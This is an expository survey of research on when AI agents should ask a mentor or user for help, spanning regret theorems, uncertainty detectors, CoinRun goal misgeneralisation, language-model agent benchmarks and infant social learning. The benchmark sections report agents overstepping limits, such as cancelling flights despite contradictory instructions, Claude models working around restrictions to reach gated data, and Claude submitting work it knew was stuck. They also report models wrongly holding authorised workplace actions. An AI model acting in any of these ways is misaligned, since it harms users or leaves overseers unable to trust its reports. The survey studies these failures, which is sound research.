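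This works only if the number of sections is neither too small nor too large. With 1,000, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, the sections would be so narrow that the wrong action would be hardly dangerous, and even an agent that always chose wrongly would have at least a 61% chance of surviving. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that whenever the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent fails for some number of sections in between, even if it knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

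The theorem concerns the worst possible mentor policy, such as a rule that switches 10,000 times between a flat floor and a cliff. No real parent follows such a rule, and the agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a simpler class.

### Which mentors an agent can learn from

Learning theorists measure the complexity of a class of policies in two main ways. One is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. An example is the class of policies that walk down slopes up to some angle and stay at the top of anything steeper. For any one slope, some of these policies walk and others stay. But for any two different slopes, no policy stays at the top of the gentler one and walks down the steeper one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the environment with many sections, the VC dimension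 equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit as sections are added.

The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing the inputs one at a time. It is infinite for the slope policies because the opponent can always pick an angle between the steepest slope the learner knows to be walkable and the gentlest it knows to be too steep, and then decide that the learner's answer was wrong.

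Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that expected regret and the rate of querying can both fall to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or from one with finite VC dimension when the inputs are "smooth". Inputs are smooth if the chance that one falls in any given set is at most $1/\sigma$ times what it would be if inputs were spread evenly. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, for example, a band containing 1% of all slopes gets at most 10% of the inputs. Slopes that turn up more or less at random stay within this limit, but an opponent who keeps choosing angles in an ever-narrower gap would eventually exceed it.

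These are the same conditions under which an agent can learn when no mistake is fatal. If an agent can learn a class of policies in a harmless world, it can therefore also learn that class in a dangerous one, provided it has a mentor and can transfer answers between similar inputs. The paper leaves open whether a finite VC dimension is enough when an opponent chooses the inputs freely.

### The algorithm on a slope

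Plaut and colleagues, a slightly larger team, later gave a simpler version of the algorithm. It combines a default learner, which could be any standard method that works when mistakes are harmless, with a rule for asking:

1. The default learner proposes an action for the current input.
2. The agent finds the nearest input at which it has asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If this input is further away than a set distance $\varepsilon$, the agent asks, does what the mentor does and stores the answer.
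4. Otherwise it carries out the proposal.

The agent also checks with the mentor at random steps, and the default learner learns from these checks.

Suppose the input is the angle of a slope and $\varepsilon$ is 3°. The mentor walks down slopes up to 20° and stays at the top of steeper ones. The default learner at first proposes to walk down every slope.

| Step | Slope | Proposal | Nearest stored slope with that answer | What happens |
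|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | Walk | None | Asks, and the mentor walks |
| 2 | 12° | Walk | 10° | Walks |
| 3 | 19° | Walk | 10° | Asks, and the mentor walks |
| 4 | 30° | Walk | 19° | Asks, and the mentor stays |
| 5 | 28° | Walk | 19° | Asks, and the mentor stays |
| 6 | 21° | Walk | 19° | Walks, although the mentor would stay |
| 7 | 24° | Walk | 19° | Asks, and the mentor stays; this is also a random check, so the learner updates |
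| 8 | 25° | Stay | 24° | Stays |

At step 5 the agent has already asked about a slope only 2° away, but the mentor chose to stay there rather than walk. No nearby answer supports walking, so the agent asks again. A rule based only on the distance to earlier questions, and not on the mentor's answers, would have let it walk down a 28° slope.

At step 6 the agent mistakenly walks without asking, because the slope is close to one that the mentor walked down. With $L$ at 0.01 per degree, local generalisation limits the added risk from walking to at most 2 percentage points. The 18-month-olds, by contrast, relied on their mothers most when a slope was close to their own limit. The algorithm asks because an input is unfamiliar, and a slope near the limit can be familiar.

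If the default learner never changed, the agent would repeat this mistake on every slope of 21°. The random checks make such mistakes rarer, and the distance rule limits the risk each one adds. If the learner makes at most $M$ mistakes, the total added risk is at most $L\varepsilon M$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ lowers the limit on each mistake's added risk, but the agent has to ask more questions because the stored answers must be closer together.

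In one dimension, Plaut and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ and the rate of random checks so that the number of queries grows like $T^{3/4}$ while the added risk shrinks slowly, like $T^{-1/4}\log T$. If all the other factors in these formulas equal 1, an agent that runs for 10,000 steps asks for help on about 10% of them, and the theorem limits its added risk to 0.92. Over 100 million steps, the agent asks on 1% of them and the limit falls to 0.18. These are worst-case limits, so a real agent may do far better, but they are too loose to certify a robot.

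### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could avoid every catastrophe without accomplishing much. The larger team's main result is that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in environments where errors can be irreversible.

Here the agent's actions determine where it goes next, and a comparison made only in the states it reaches would excuse an agent that had trapped itself. Plaut and colleagues instead let the mentor and the agent start from the same place and go their separate ways:

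$$\text{Regret}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\bigl(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t)\bigr)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $s^m_t$ is the mentor's state at step $t$, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's state and action, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the Heaven or Hell problem, if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is $T-1$.

The analysis splits the agent's regret in two by considering what payoff the mentor would have received by acting in the agent's states. The first part measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and the second measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's would be in those same states. The analysis bounds the first part by treating any departure from where the mentor would have gone as if it were a catastrophe. This works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff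 function that satisfies local generalisation, including one chosen to represent the chance of ending up somewhere else.

The resulting bound is $T+1$ times the total added risk from the catastrophe problem. For example, if the total added chance of going astray over 10,000 steps is 0.01, and an agent that goes astray loses at most 1 point per step, the bound on its average loss is about 100 points, or 0.01 per step. The total risk had to shrink, not just the average, because if the total stayed at 1, the bound would exceed all the reward available and guarantee nothing.

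The guarantee gets much weaker as $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, grows. Both the regret and the number of queries grow roughly like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Numbers describing a state | Exponent | Share of steps with a query over a million steps | Steps before that share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 10% | 1 million |
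| 10 | 0.95 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 0.995 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

If each state were described by ten numbers, too few to cover all the joints of a humanoid robot, the agent would need help on more than half of its first million steps. It would need so much help because covering a space of many dimensions takes an enormous number of examples. The danger of errors has little effect, since Ortner and Ryabko had found the same exponent for agents in environments where every error is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent a record of the mentor's past behaviour at the start would greatly reduce the number of questions. Leaving irrelevant details out of the description of each state would also help, if the designers knew which details were irrelevant.

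### Agents that can do better than their mentors

Plaut and colleagues' agent is designed only to match its mentor, and since it never uses rewards, it cannot learn to do better. Two earlier designs can surpass the mentor, but both need more knowledge at the start.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) is meant for jobs such as controlling a spaceship or performing surgery, where a simulator cannot reproduce everything that matters. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must choose the best action with at least some small probability and must never enter a trap, a state that permanently reduces the reward the agent can earn.

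The agent divides its life into intervals. At the start of each, it picks a hypothesis at random, giving likelier ones a better chance, and plans the best policy for it. Before every action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If the advisor might take that action under all of them, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. If at least one hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take it, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor and learns from what happens.

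Suppose the advisor picks at random from 20 safe actions, only one of which is good, so it chooses well 5% of the time. The agent can learn from the advisor that all 20 are safe and from the rewards which one is best, then choose that one nearly every time. Kosoy measures this agent's regret against the best possible policy instead of the advisor's. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on the number of delegations grows about tenfold and the limit on total regret grows a thousandfold, so the limit on regret per step falls.

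The advisor in this scheme can be mediocre but must never enter a trap. An advisor who does so even once in 10,000 choices could lead the agent to mistake a fatal action for a safe one. The finite number of states also makes the task easier, because an agent that runs for long enough could ask about every state.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dropped the limit on states. Their agent has a prior over an infinite list of possible worlds, in which what happens next can depend on everything that has happened before, and another over possible mentors. It ranks the worlds by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

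$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V^\pi_\nu,$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of worlds it kept and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$.

Suppose an agent is choosing between a familiar path and a shortcut. It gives 97% of its belief to three possible worlds and the remaining 3% to others.

| World | Probability | Value of the shortcut | Value of the familiar path |
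|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 30% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 7% | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that averaged over the worlds would take the shortcut. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps all three worlds. The shortcut's worst value is 0, so the agent takes the familiar path. With $\beta$ at 0.85, it would ignore world C and take the shortcut.

A pessimist that explored on its own would learn very little, so this agent sometimes defers to the mentor. It draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs, then estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the estimate beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it lets the real mentor act. It also defers when every option has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's and that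 its probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if a mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to favour the action with the higher reward.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event within a chosen limit of computational complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The proof uses an alternative world that is identical to the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, the agent's observations fit both worlds equally well, so it can't rule out the alternative. As long as the alternative is among the worlds the agent considers, any action that would cause the event has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor.

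Designers can therefore protect against a disaster without describing it or even thinking of it, which no list of forbidden actions can do. However, the agent must be extremely pessimistic. The chance of failure is at most $1-\beta$ divided by the prior probability of the twin. If that prior is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance of failure of at most 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act for a long time at the start would help, because the agent's beliefs would then be more concentrated on the true world and its twin. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence, so if the mentor causes an accident once, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent causing the same accident again.

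| Agent | What it has at the start | Environments | Compared with its mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's | A finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor | A finite number of states | Approaches the best possible reward, even if the advisor rarely does |
| Cohen and Hutter's | Priors over infinitely many worlds and mentors | Any world in the prior | At least as good eventually, and sometimes better |
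| Plaut and colleagues' | A known class of policies and a measure of distance | Infinitely many states, with answers that carry over between similar ones | Nearly as good |

Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with the mentor starting from wherever the agent has ended up, so a trapped agent could still match the mentor. Only their safety theorem offers protection against traps. They also give no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level, and no practical way to run it except with a very simple set of worlds. Ebtekar and Cohen have since proved a stronger result for a similar agent with several mentors. The agent's regret relative to the best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, and its own policy does not trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so. They leave a computable version to future work.

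### Where the assumptions can fail

Plaut and colleagues' agent avoids these enormous calculations because it only has to measure how far a state is from earlier ones. But the theorem requires it to measure perfectly, and the distance has to reflect danger. Suppose the robot on the slopes records only the angle. The distance between a wet 12° slope and a dry one is then zero, and local generalisation would require the mentor's action on the dry slope to be just as safe on the wet one. But walking down is less safe on the wet slope, and the robot would do it without asking. Infants in slippery shoes did better, since they turned to their mothers on slopes that looked the same as before.

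The designers can add wetness to the description, but they must think of it in advance, and every number they add means the agent must ask more questions. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent only needs to detect that a state is unfamiliar, without knowing which features make it so. They acknowledge that perfect detection remains a major open problem.

The theorems also assume that a mentor is always available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) note that this may become impractical as the number of AI systems grows, and they examine what an agent can do without a mentor. Their agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and at each step it can either commit to that policy or abstain. Committing earns a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. Abstaining is safe because the reward is always 0, but the agent doesn't find out what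 would have happened if it had committed.

Caution is provably necessary, but it also has provable limits. An agent that always commits at the first step, however strange the input, can have infinite expected regret if extreme inputs are common enough. But if every input is far from anything familiar, no agent can safely learn whether committing would be beneficial, and the only reasonable choice is to abstain forever.

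Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains in any situation farther than $\ln T$ from the familiar ones. Within that distance, it divides the space into small regions and commits in each one until it has enough evidence that committing there does harm. For a run of a million steps, the distance is about 14. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a mistake within it loses at most about 14 points, which the agent can make up over the rest of its run. The algorithm's regret per step falls to zero as long as the inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

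The agent thus learns from its own small accidents instead of the mentor's answers. This is reasonable where small accidents give warning of large ones, as when someone becomes more careful about food after a bad meal. It does not help at a cliff edge, where the reward changes abruptly and violates the assumption.

In all the schemes with a mentor, the mentor's choice takes effect in the same step as the agent's request, so the theorems don't account for delay. A slow mentor only delays a robot at the top of a staircase, which can stand still until the answer comes. But a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres while it waits two seconds for a reply. To benefit from asking, the car would have to recognise an unfamiliar stretch of road early enough to stop before reaching it.

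## Whether trained agents recognise when they need help

The theorems on asking for help assume that an agent can measure perfectly how far a new state is from familiar ones. Trained neural networks have no such built-in measure. A policy network assigns a probability to each action for any camera image, even one unlike anything in its training. Designers therefore add a detector that scores how uncertain the situation is, and the agent asks for help when the score passes a threshold.

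### Detecting an unfamiliar state

The cheapest detector uses the action probabilities themselves. Suppose that a robot on a landing can walk forward, climb down backwards or wait. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 show a strong preference, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 show almost none. Entropy expresses this spread as a single number,

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. It is 0.39 in the first case and 1.09 in the second, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three actions. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot would act in the first case and ask in the second. However, entropy measures how strongly the policy prefers an action, not whether the action is right. A policy can give 99% to a fatal step because the same step was correct throughout training. It can also be split between two equally safe actions, and then asking wastes the overseer's time.

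Designers can instead train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. The networks tend to agree on situations well covered by their training examples, but training doesn't force them to agree elsewhere. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how EnsembleDAgger, a method for learning from an expert, uses this. The learner gets control only if its action is close to the expert's and the networks' actions vary by less than a set limit. Checking for disagreement misses errors that all the networks share. If ten networks have been trained only on dry floors, all ten may output a normal walking action on a wet one. The check can also signal a need for help when there is none, because the networks may disagree about whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right when both are safe.

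A third kind of detector measures how far a new state is from familiar ones. Deep SVDD, a common version, trains a network to map familiar states to points close to a centre. The further a new state's point is from that centre, the more unfamiliar the detector rates it. The input can be the raw image or the agent's internal representation, which is the list of numbers its policy network computes from the image before choosing an action. With raw images, a small hazard may affect the distance less than a change of wallpaper does. The internal representation omits much irrelevant detail, but it may also omit the hazard.

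Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the probability threshold that decides when a robot asks for help. Designers collect calibration situations in which they know the right action, and record the probability the policy gave that action. With 99 situations and a permitted error rate of 10%, they set the threshold at the highest probability that at least 90 of the 99 reached. If the threshold is 0.3, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.3 in a new situation, and acts only if exactly one is left. It would therefore act if the probabilities were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, but ask for help if they were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

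This procedure guarantees that the robot will act wrongly without asking in at most 10% of new situations on average. But all the errors could occur in rare, dangerous situations. The guarantee also requires new situations to come from the same source as the calibration ones, so it doesn't hold in unfamiliar surroundings, where the Blocker trained on Atari games also became unreliable. Lower error rates require more calibration situations, and guaranteeing at most one error in 1,000 takes at least 999.

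### Asking for help after the coin has moved

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the far right. An agent trained on these levels learns to run right, and it keeps doing so even when the coin is elsewhere, often jumping over it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions. The agent still plays skilfully, so its movements show no sign of confusion.

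Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could solve this. They trained one agent on standard levels and ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, was the mentor and chose the action whenever the first agent asked for help. The first agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. The researchers compared detectors at equal rates of asking and did not deduct points for asking.

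They tried five scores based on the action probabilities, including entropy and the probability of the most likely action. They used the standard levels to set a threshold for each score. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its score was among the most uncertain 20% of scores from those levels. With each of the five scores, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. None of the scores worked significantly better than the others.

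A threshold that would have made the agent ask for help on 20% of steps in the standard levels also made it ask on about 20% of steps in the levels where the coin had been moved. By this measure, the new levels were no more unusual on average. The agent rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, after it had gone past the coin's new position. In CoinRun the agent loses 10 points by asking too late, but help would be of little use to an agent that asked only after walking off a staircase.

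Deep SVDD did better, clearly with the agent's internal representation but only barely with raw images, in which the coin takes up very few pixels. Trinh and colleagues also compared all the detectors with an agent that asked for help at random moments. Random asking significantly outperformed the five probability scores and roughly equalled Deep SVDD. The researchers suspect random asking worked because it spread the questions over the whole level, so the mentor could steer the agent towards the coin before it was too late. The better version of Deep SVDD also spread its questions out, but the researchers found no link between those questions and the appearance of the coin.

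To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers used RL to train two policies for when to ask the mentor for help, training them on the new levels. This would be impossible in most real uses, since nobody knows the new conditions in advance. Both policies far outperformed every detector and beat the mentor playing alone. The policy given the game's images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where the coin often happened to be.

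This suggests that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin. Running right had always been enough to earn the reward, so training did not require the network to represent what the coin looked like. A detector that relies on that representation could not then flag a problem with the coin's position. New walkers at the edge of a 90 cm drop are in a similar situation, because nothing makes them doubt.

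### Handing control to an expert

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. At each step, a novice either acts or hands control to an expert, and it can take control back later. The novice has mastered its training tasks but has no contact with the expert until the test, when the tasks change.

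Here help has a price. Each step under the expert's control costs

$$\alpha\,\bar R,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward that the expert earns per step and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the expert typically earns 10 points in 50 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.2. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, handing over the whole task costs 5 of the 10 points, and with $\alpha$ at 1 it leaves nothing. Danesh and colleagues scored each method over a range of prices, because users differ in how much they value an expert's time.

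A novice agent that has never interacted with the expert has no examples from which to set its threshold for asking for help. The researchers therefore simulated the interaction on the training tasks, using a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the real novice as the expert. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments.

None of the 23 methods compared was best in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, again beat more elaborate methods in several environments. Scores based on the network's outputs significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun experiment. A designer therefore has to test a detector on the task in question, preferably under conditions the agent has not seen, rather than rely on the detector's reputation.

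Danesh and colleagues also investigated why the methods fell short. Choosing the thresholds with full knowledge of the test made little difference in most environments, so poor thresholds were not the main problem. Replacing the detectors with a policy that had learned when to ask in the test environment improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments, so comparing one score with one threshold is apparently too simple a rule. In 15 environments, these learned policies did better when they received direct observations of the environment than when they received only the novice's internal representation or action probabilities. So in other environments as well as CoinRun, a network trained only to act often fails to retain the information needed to determine when it should not act. However, the experts were all programs, and the penalty for getting help never varied within a task,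 whereas interrupting a surgeon is more disruptive at some moments than at others.

### Language-model agents and missing information

Language-model agents that write software, manage files or book travel can ask questions in words, and many have a built-in tool for doing so. They may need to ask because they lack a fact, such as which of two files the user means, or because they know what to do but lack permission to do it.

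In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested the first kind of asking by removing or muddling three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task was to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, without a definition of "quick". A simulated colleague supplied the missing information if a question targeted one of the gaps, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

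When given all the information, the four models tested completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks. When they had to ask for what was missing, they completed between 5% and 39%. Many gaps became apparent only after the work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% from the written task alone, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of what it needs.

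In 45% of the failures in one category, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Psychologists who study young children would call this a failure of control rather than of monitoring. The two GPT models seldom noticed a gap. They usually chose the right tool but gave it wrong values, with no sign of doubt.

Training can improve a model's ability to recognise when it needs help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a smaller model with 0.3 points for each question that targeted a real gap and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. A version trained only on databases also improved at programming, and one trained only on programming improved at databases, which suggests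 that the model had learned something general about recognising what it could not work out alone.

More recent models still ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave out part of what they want. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were about things the task didn't require. *LHAW* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs.

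### Permission before an irreversible action

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) studied permission with 156 short scenarios, many in pairs that differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent is about to move a thumbnail image to the trash in one version and delete it permanently in the other. Ten models chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a fact or refuse. Three computer-science students supplied the reference answers by majority vote.

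The models went ahead in 20% to 59% of the cases where the students would have held back, nearly always to ask something, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have gone ahead. The students often disagreed with one another, so some of the models' apparent errors are matters of opinion. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models acted, by 17 percentage points for the least responsive model and 63 for the most responsive. Rewording the question without changing the choice altered how often one model acted by up to 52.5 points.

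The models asked less often when they had to do the work themselves, which is a larger problem for safety. Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to question the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question, and every other model also asked less often. The experiment cannot explain the drop, because the tasks also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission. But it does show that a model's judgments about when an agent should ask do not reliably predict when the model itself will ask.

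*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured only what agents did. Each of its 263 tasks is paired with a version containing one change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a contradiction in the instructions or a tool that fails. Across 17 models, agents handled 80.6% of the ordinary tasks correctly but declined or queried only 59.1% of the altered ones. They held back no more reliably when a task would change something than when it only called for a report.

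Some agents acted first and found the problem afterwards, like the CoinRun agent at the right-hand wall. When asked to cancel a flight and book another, seven of the models cancelled the flight before noticing that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. In other cases the agent received the warning in time and ignored it. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

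Similar behaviour occurs outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its Claude models worked around a restriction, for example to reach data that required a token or a fee.

### Asking too much and asking too little

An agent could avoid every one of these failures by asking before each action, but then the user might as well do the work. A simple calculation shows where the balance lies. Let $p$ be the chance that acting alone would be a mistake, $H$ the cost of that mistake and $c$ the cost of a question. If the answer always prevents the mistake, asking is worthwhile when

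$$pH>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{H}.$$

Suppose that answering a question takes a minute of the user's time. If the agent moves the wrong file to the trash, the user needs two minutes to recover it, so the agent should ask first only if it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If the agent permanently deletes the wrong file, the user needs 200 minutes to recreate it, so the agent should ask if the chance of a mistake is above 0.5%. Whether to ask therefore depends on both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do. A detector of unfamiliar states can at best estimate the chance, so the agent needs a separate estimate of the harm.

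In Pochampally's test, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite missed 20.2% of the cases that called for holding back and held back needlessly in 29.0% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 54.8% and held back needlessly in 19.4%. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 actions called for a question, Flash-Lite would miss about 10 of them and hold back needlessly about 276 times, while Sol would miss about 27 and hold back needlessly about 184 times.

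| Agent | Missed requests | Needless requests | Useful requests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.1 | 275.5 | 39.9 | $10.1H+315.4c$ |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4 | 184.3 | 22.6 | $27.4H+206.9c$ |

The agent that asks more is better if a missed request does more than about six times as much harm as a question. A missed request before deleting files or sending money would easily exceed that ratio, while one before changing the colour of a chart would not. If only 5 of the 1,000 actions called for a question, the ratio would have to exceed about 55, so frequent asking is harder to justify where danger is rare.

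Models can also be too cautious. In *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026), 30 language model configurations decided whether to allow 106 workplace actions or hold them for a person. They wrongly held 28.1% of the authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones. In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients using an unlawful calculation, and all 30 configurations held the action. In a matching scenario, the agent is about to send a single notice that signed checks confirm is lawful and correct, and 24 of the 30 still held it. Those 24 seem to have responded to the resemblance to a known scandal and given too little weight to the evidence that the risk had been dealt with.

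The exact error rates depend on whose judgement counts as correct. When Serdar and Mertayak used the majority view of three other raters instead of their own labels, the rate of wrongly held actions rose to 41.1% and the rate of wrongly allowed actions fell to 0.36%. The authorised cases may also have been harder than the unsafe ones.

Serdar and Mertayak's test and Pochampally's posed different problems, which may explain why the miss rate was 1% in the first and 20% to 59% in the second. Many of Serdar and Mertayak's unsafe cases came from well-known incidents, and their instructions listed the kinds of risk that call for a person. Pochampally's scenarios mostly left the model to judge what the user would want. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule that settled each case, they were right at least 97% of the time. Models thus hold back fairly reliably when the danger is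 obvious or a rule covers it, but much less reliably when they have to work out that they should ask.

Many RL agents that control simulated robots rely on a safety critic, a network that predicts how much harm will follow from an action. Designers often bias its predictions upwards as a precaution. This can make the agent overcautious, because safe actions look nearly as bad as dangerous ones and the agent has little to learn from. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) raised the predictions mainly where the critic was uncertain and the expected harm was above average.

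In their hardest driving task, a simulated car has to press buttons while avoiding hazards.

| Agent | Average reward | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 7.51 | 10.30 |
| Ordinary critic | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Critic cautious everywhere | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Critic cautious where uncertain | 7.69 | 6.32 |

Selective caution reduced the safety cost by 39% compared with no critic, without reducing reward. The ordinary critic was even safer, but its agent accomplished only a third as much. Results varied widely, so the small difference in safety cost between the last two rows may be due to chance. Bethell and colleagues did not let the agent ask for help, though an agent could use the same uncertainty score to decide when to ask.

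The calculation assumes that every answer prevents a mistake, but needless requests can also make the answers less reliable. Serdar and Mertayak cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those approvals may well be correct, but a person who approves that many prompts may stop reading them and then approve a dangerous action.

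## Which overseer to trust, and what follows when the signal is wrong

People who approve permission prompts all day make poor overseers. Respira's *The approve button is gone. What replaces it* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran a controlled experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The share they caught, 13.6% overall, fell to 5% after fifty prompts. An agent that asked these people for permission every time would still have carried out most of the dangerous commands.

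Deferring to an overseer therefore helps only if the overseer notices danger, so a learner who can choose between overseers has to work out which ones do. Infants begin to make this distinction before they can talk.

### How infants choose whom to follow

Most comparisons of parents with experimenters do not show whether infants are responding to familiarity or expertise, because the experimenter is both less familiar and more knowledgeable about the laboratory. *Do 12‐Month‐Old Infants Trust a Competent Adult?* (Stenberg, 2013) separated familiarity from expertise in four experiments, each with 52 infants. In each, an expert and a non-expert presented an ambiguous object and gave information about it. The infants already knew both adults in two experiments and neither in the other two. Each pair included one experiment with positive information and one with negative. In all four, the infants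 looked more at the expert and acted more in line with the expert's information.

*Social cognition* (2008) gives a slower timetable, in which infants learn first from their mothers, at 14 months from a stranger they have got to know, and by 24 months from strangers in general. The ages for strangers look too late, since the 12-month-olds Stenberg studied followed experts they had only just met. Bazhydai and colleagues found that infants of that age also turned to the better-informed of two adults, and only when they needed the information.

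Infants can keep track of who has been right even if they can't tell who is an expert. *The development of social learning* (2024) describes an experiment where 8-month-olds watched faces on a screen look towards boxes where a cartoon animal might appear. One face always looked at the correct box, and another did so only a quarter of the time. The infants looked longer at places the reliable face had indicated. The first experiment had only 24 infants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Infants Can Tell If You're a Reliable Informant*. The infants could also have succeeded by learning how well each face predicted the animal, without any idea of what the person knew.

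Chow, Poulin-Dubois and Lewis tested whether infants discount misleading emotions. As *Great apes are sensitive to prior reliability of an informant* describes the study, 14-month-olds watched an adult look into containers and express joy. The containers held toys for some infants and were empty for others. The adult then looked at something behind a barrier, and infants had to crawl around the barrier to see it. Those who had seen joy over empty containers were less likely to do so. When the object was in front of the barrier, both groups followed the adult's gaze equally often, so the infants who had been misled were not simply avoiding someone who had behaved oddly.

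Zmyj, Buttelmann and colleagues (2010), in *The reliability of a model influences 14-month-olds’ imitation*, tested whether such judgements affect what infants do with an object. In each of two experiments, 64 infants watched videos of a man using familiar things either properly or absurdly, such as putting sunglasses on his face or on his foot. He then turned on a lamp by touching it with his forehead, or a light box by sitting on it. Infants who had seen him use things properly copied these actions 52% of the time in the first experiment and 59% in the second, compared with 24% and 32% for infants who had seen him use them absurdly.

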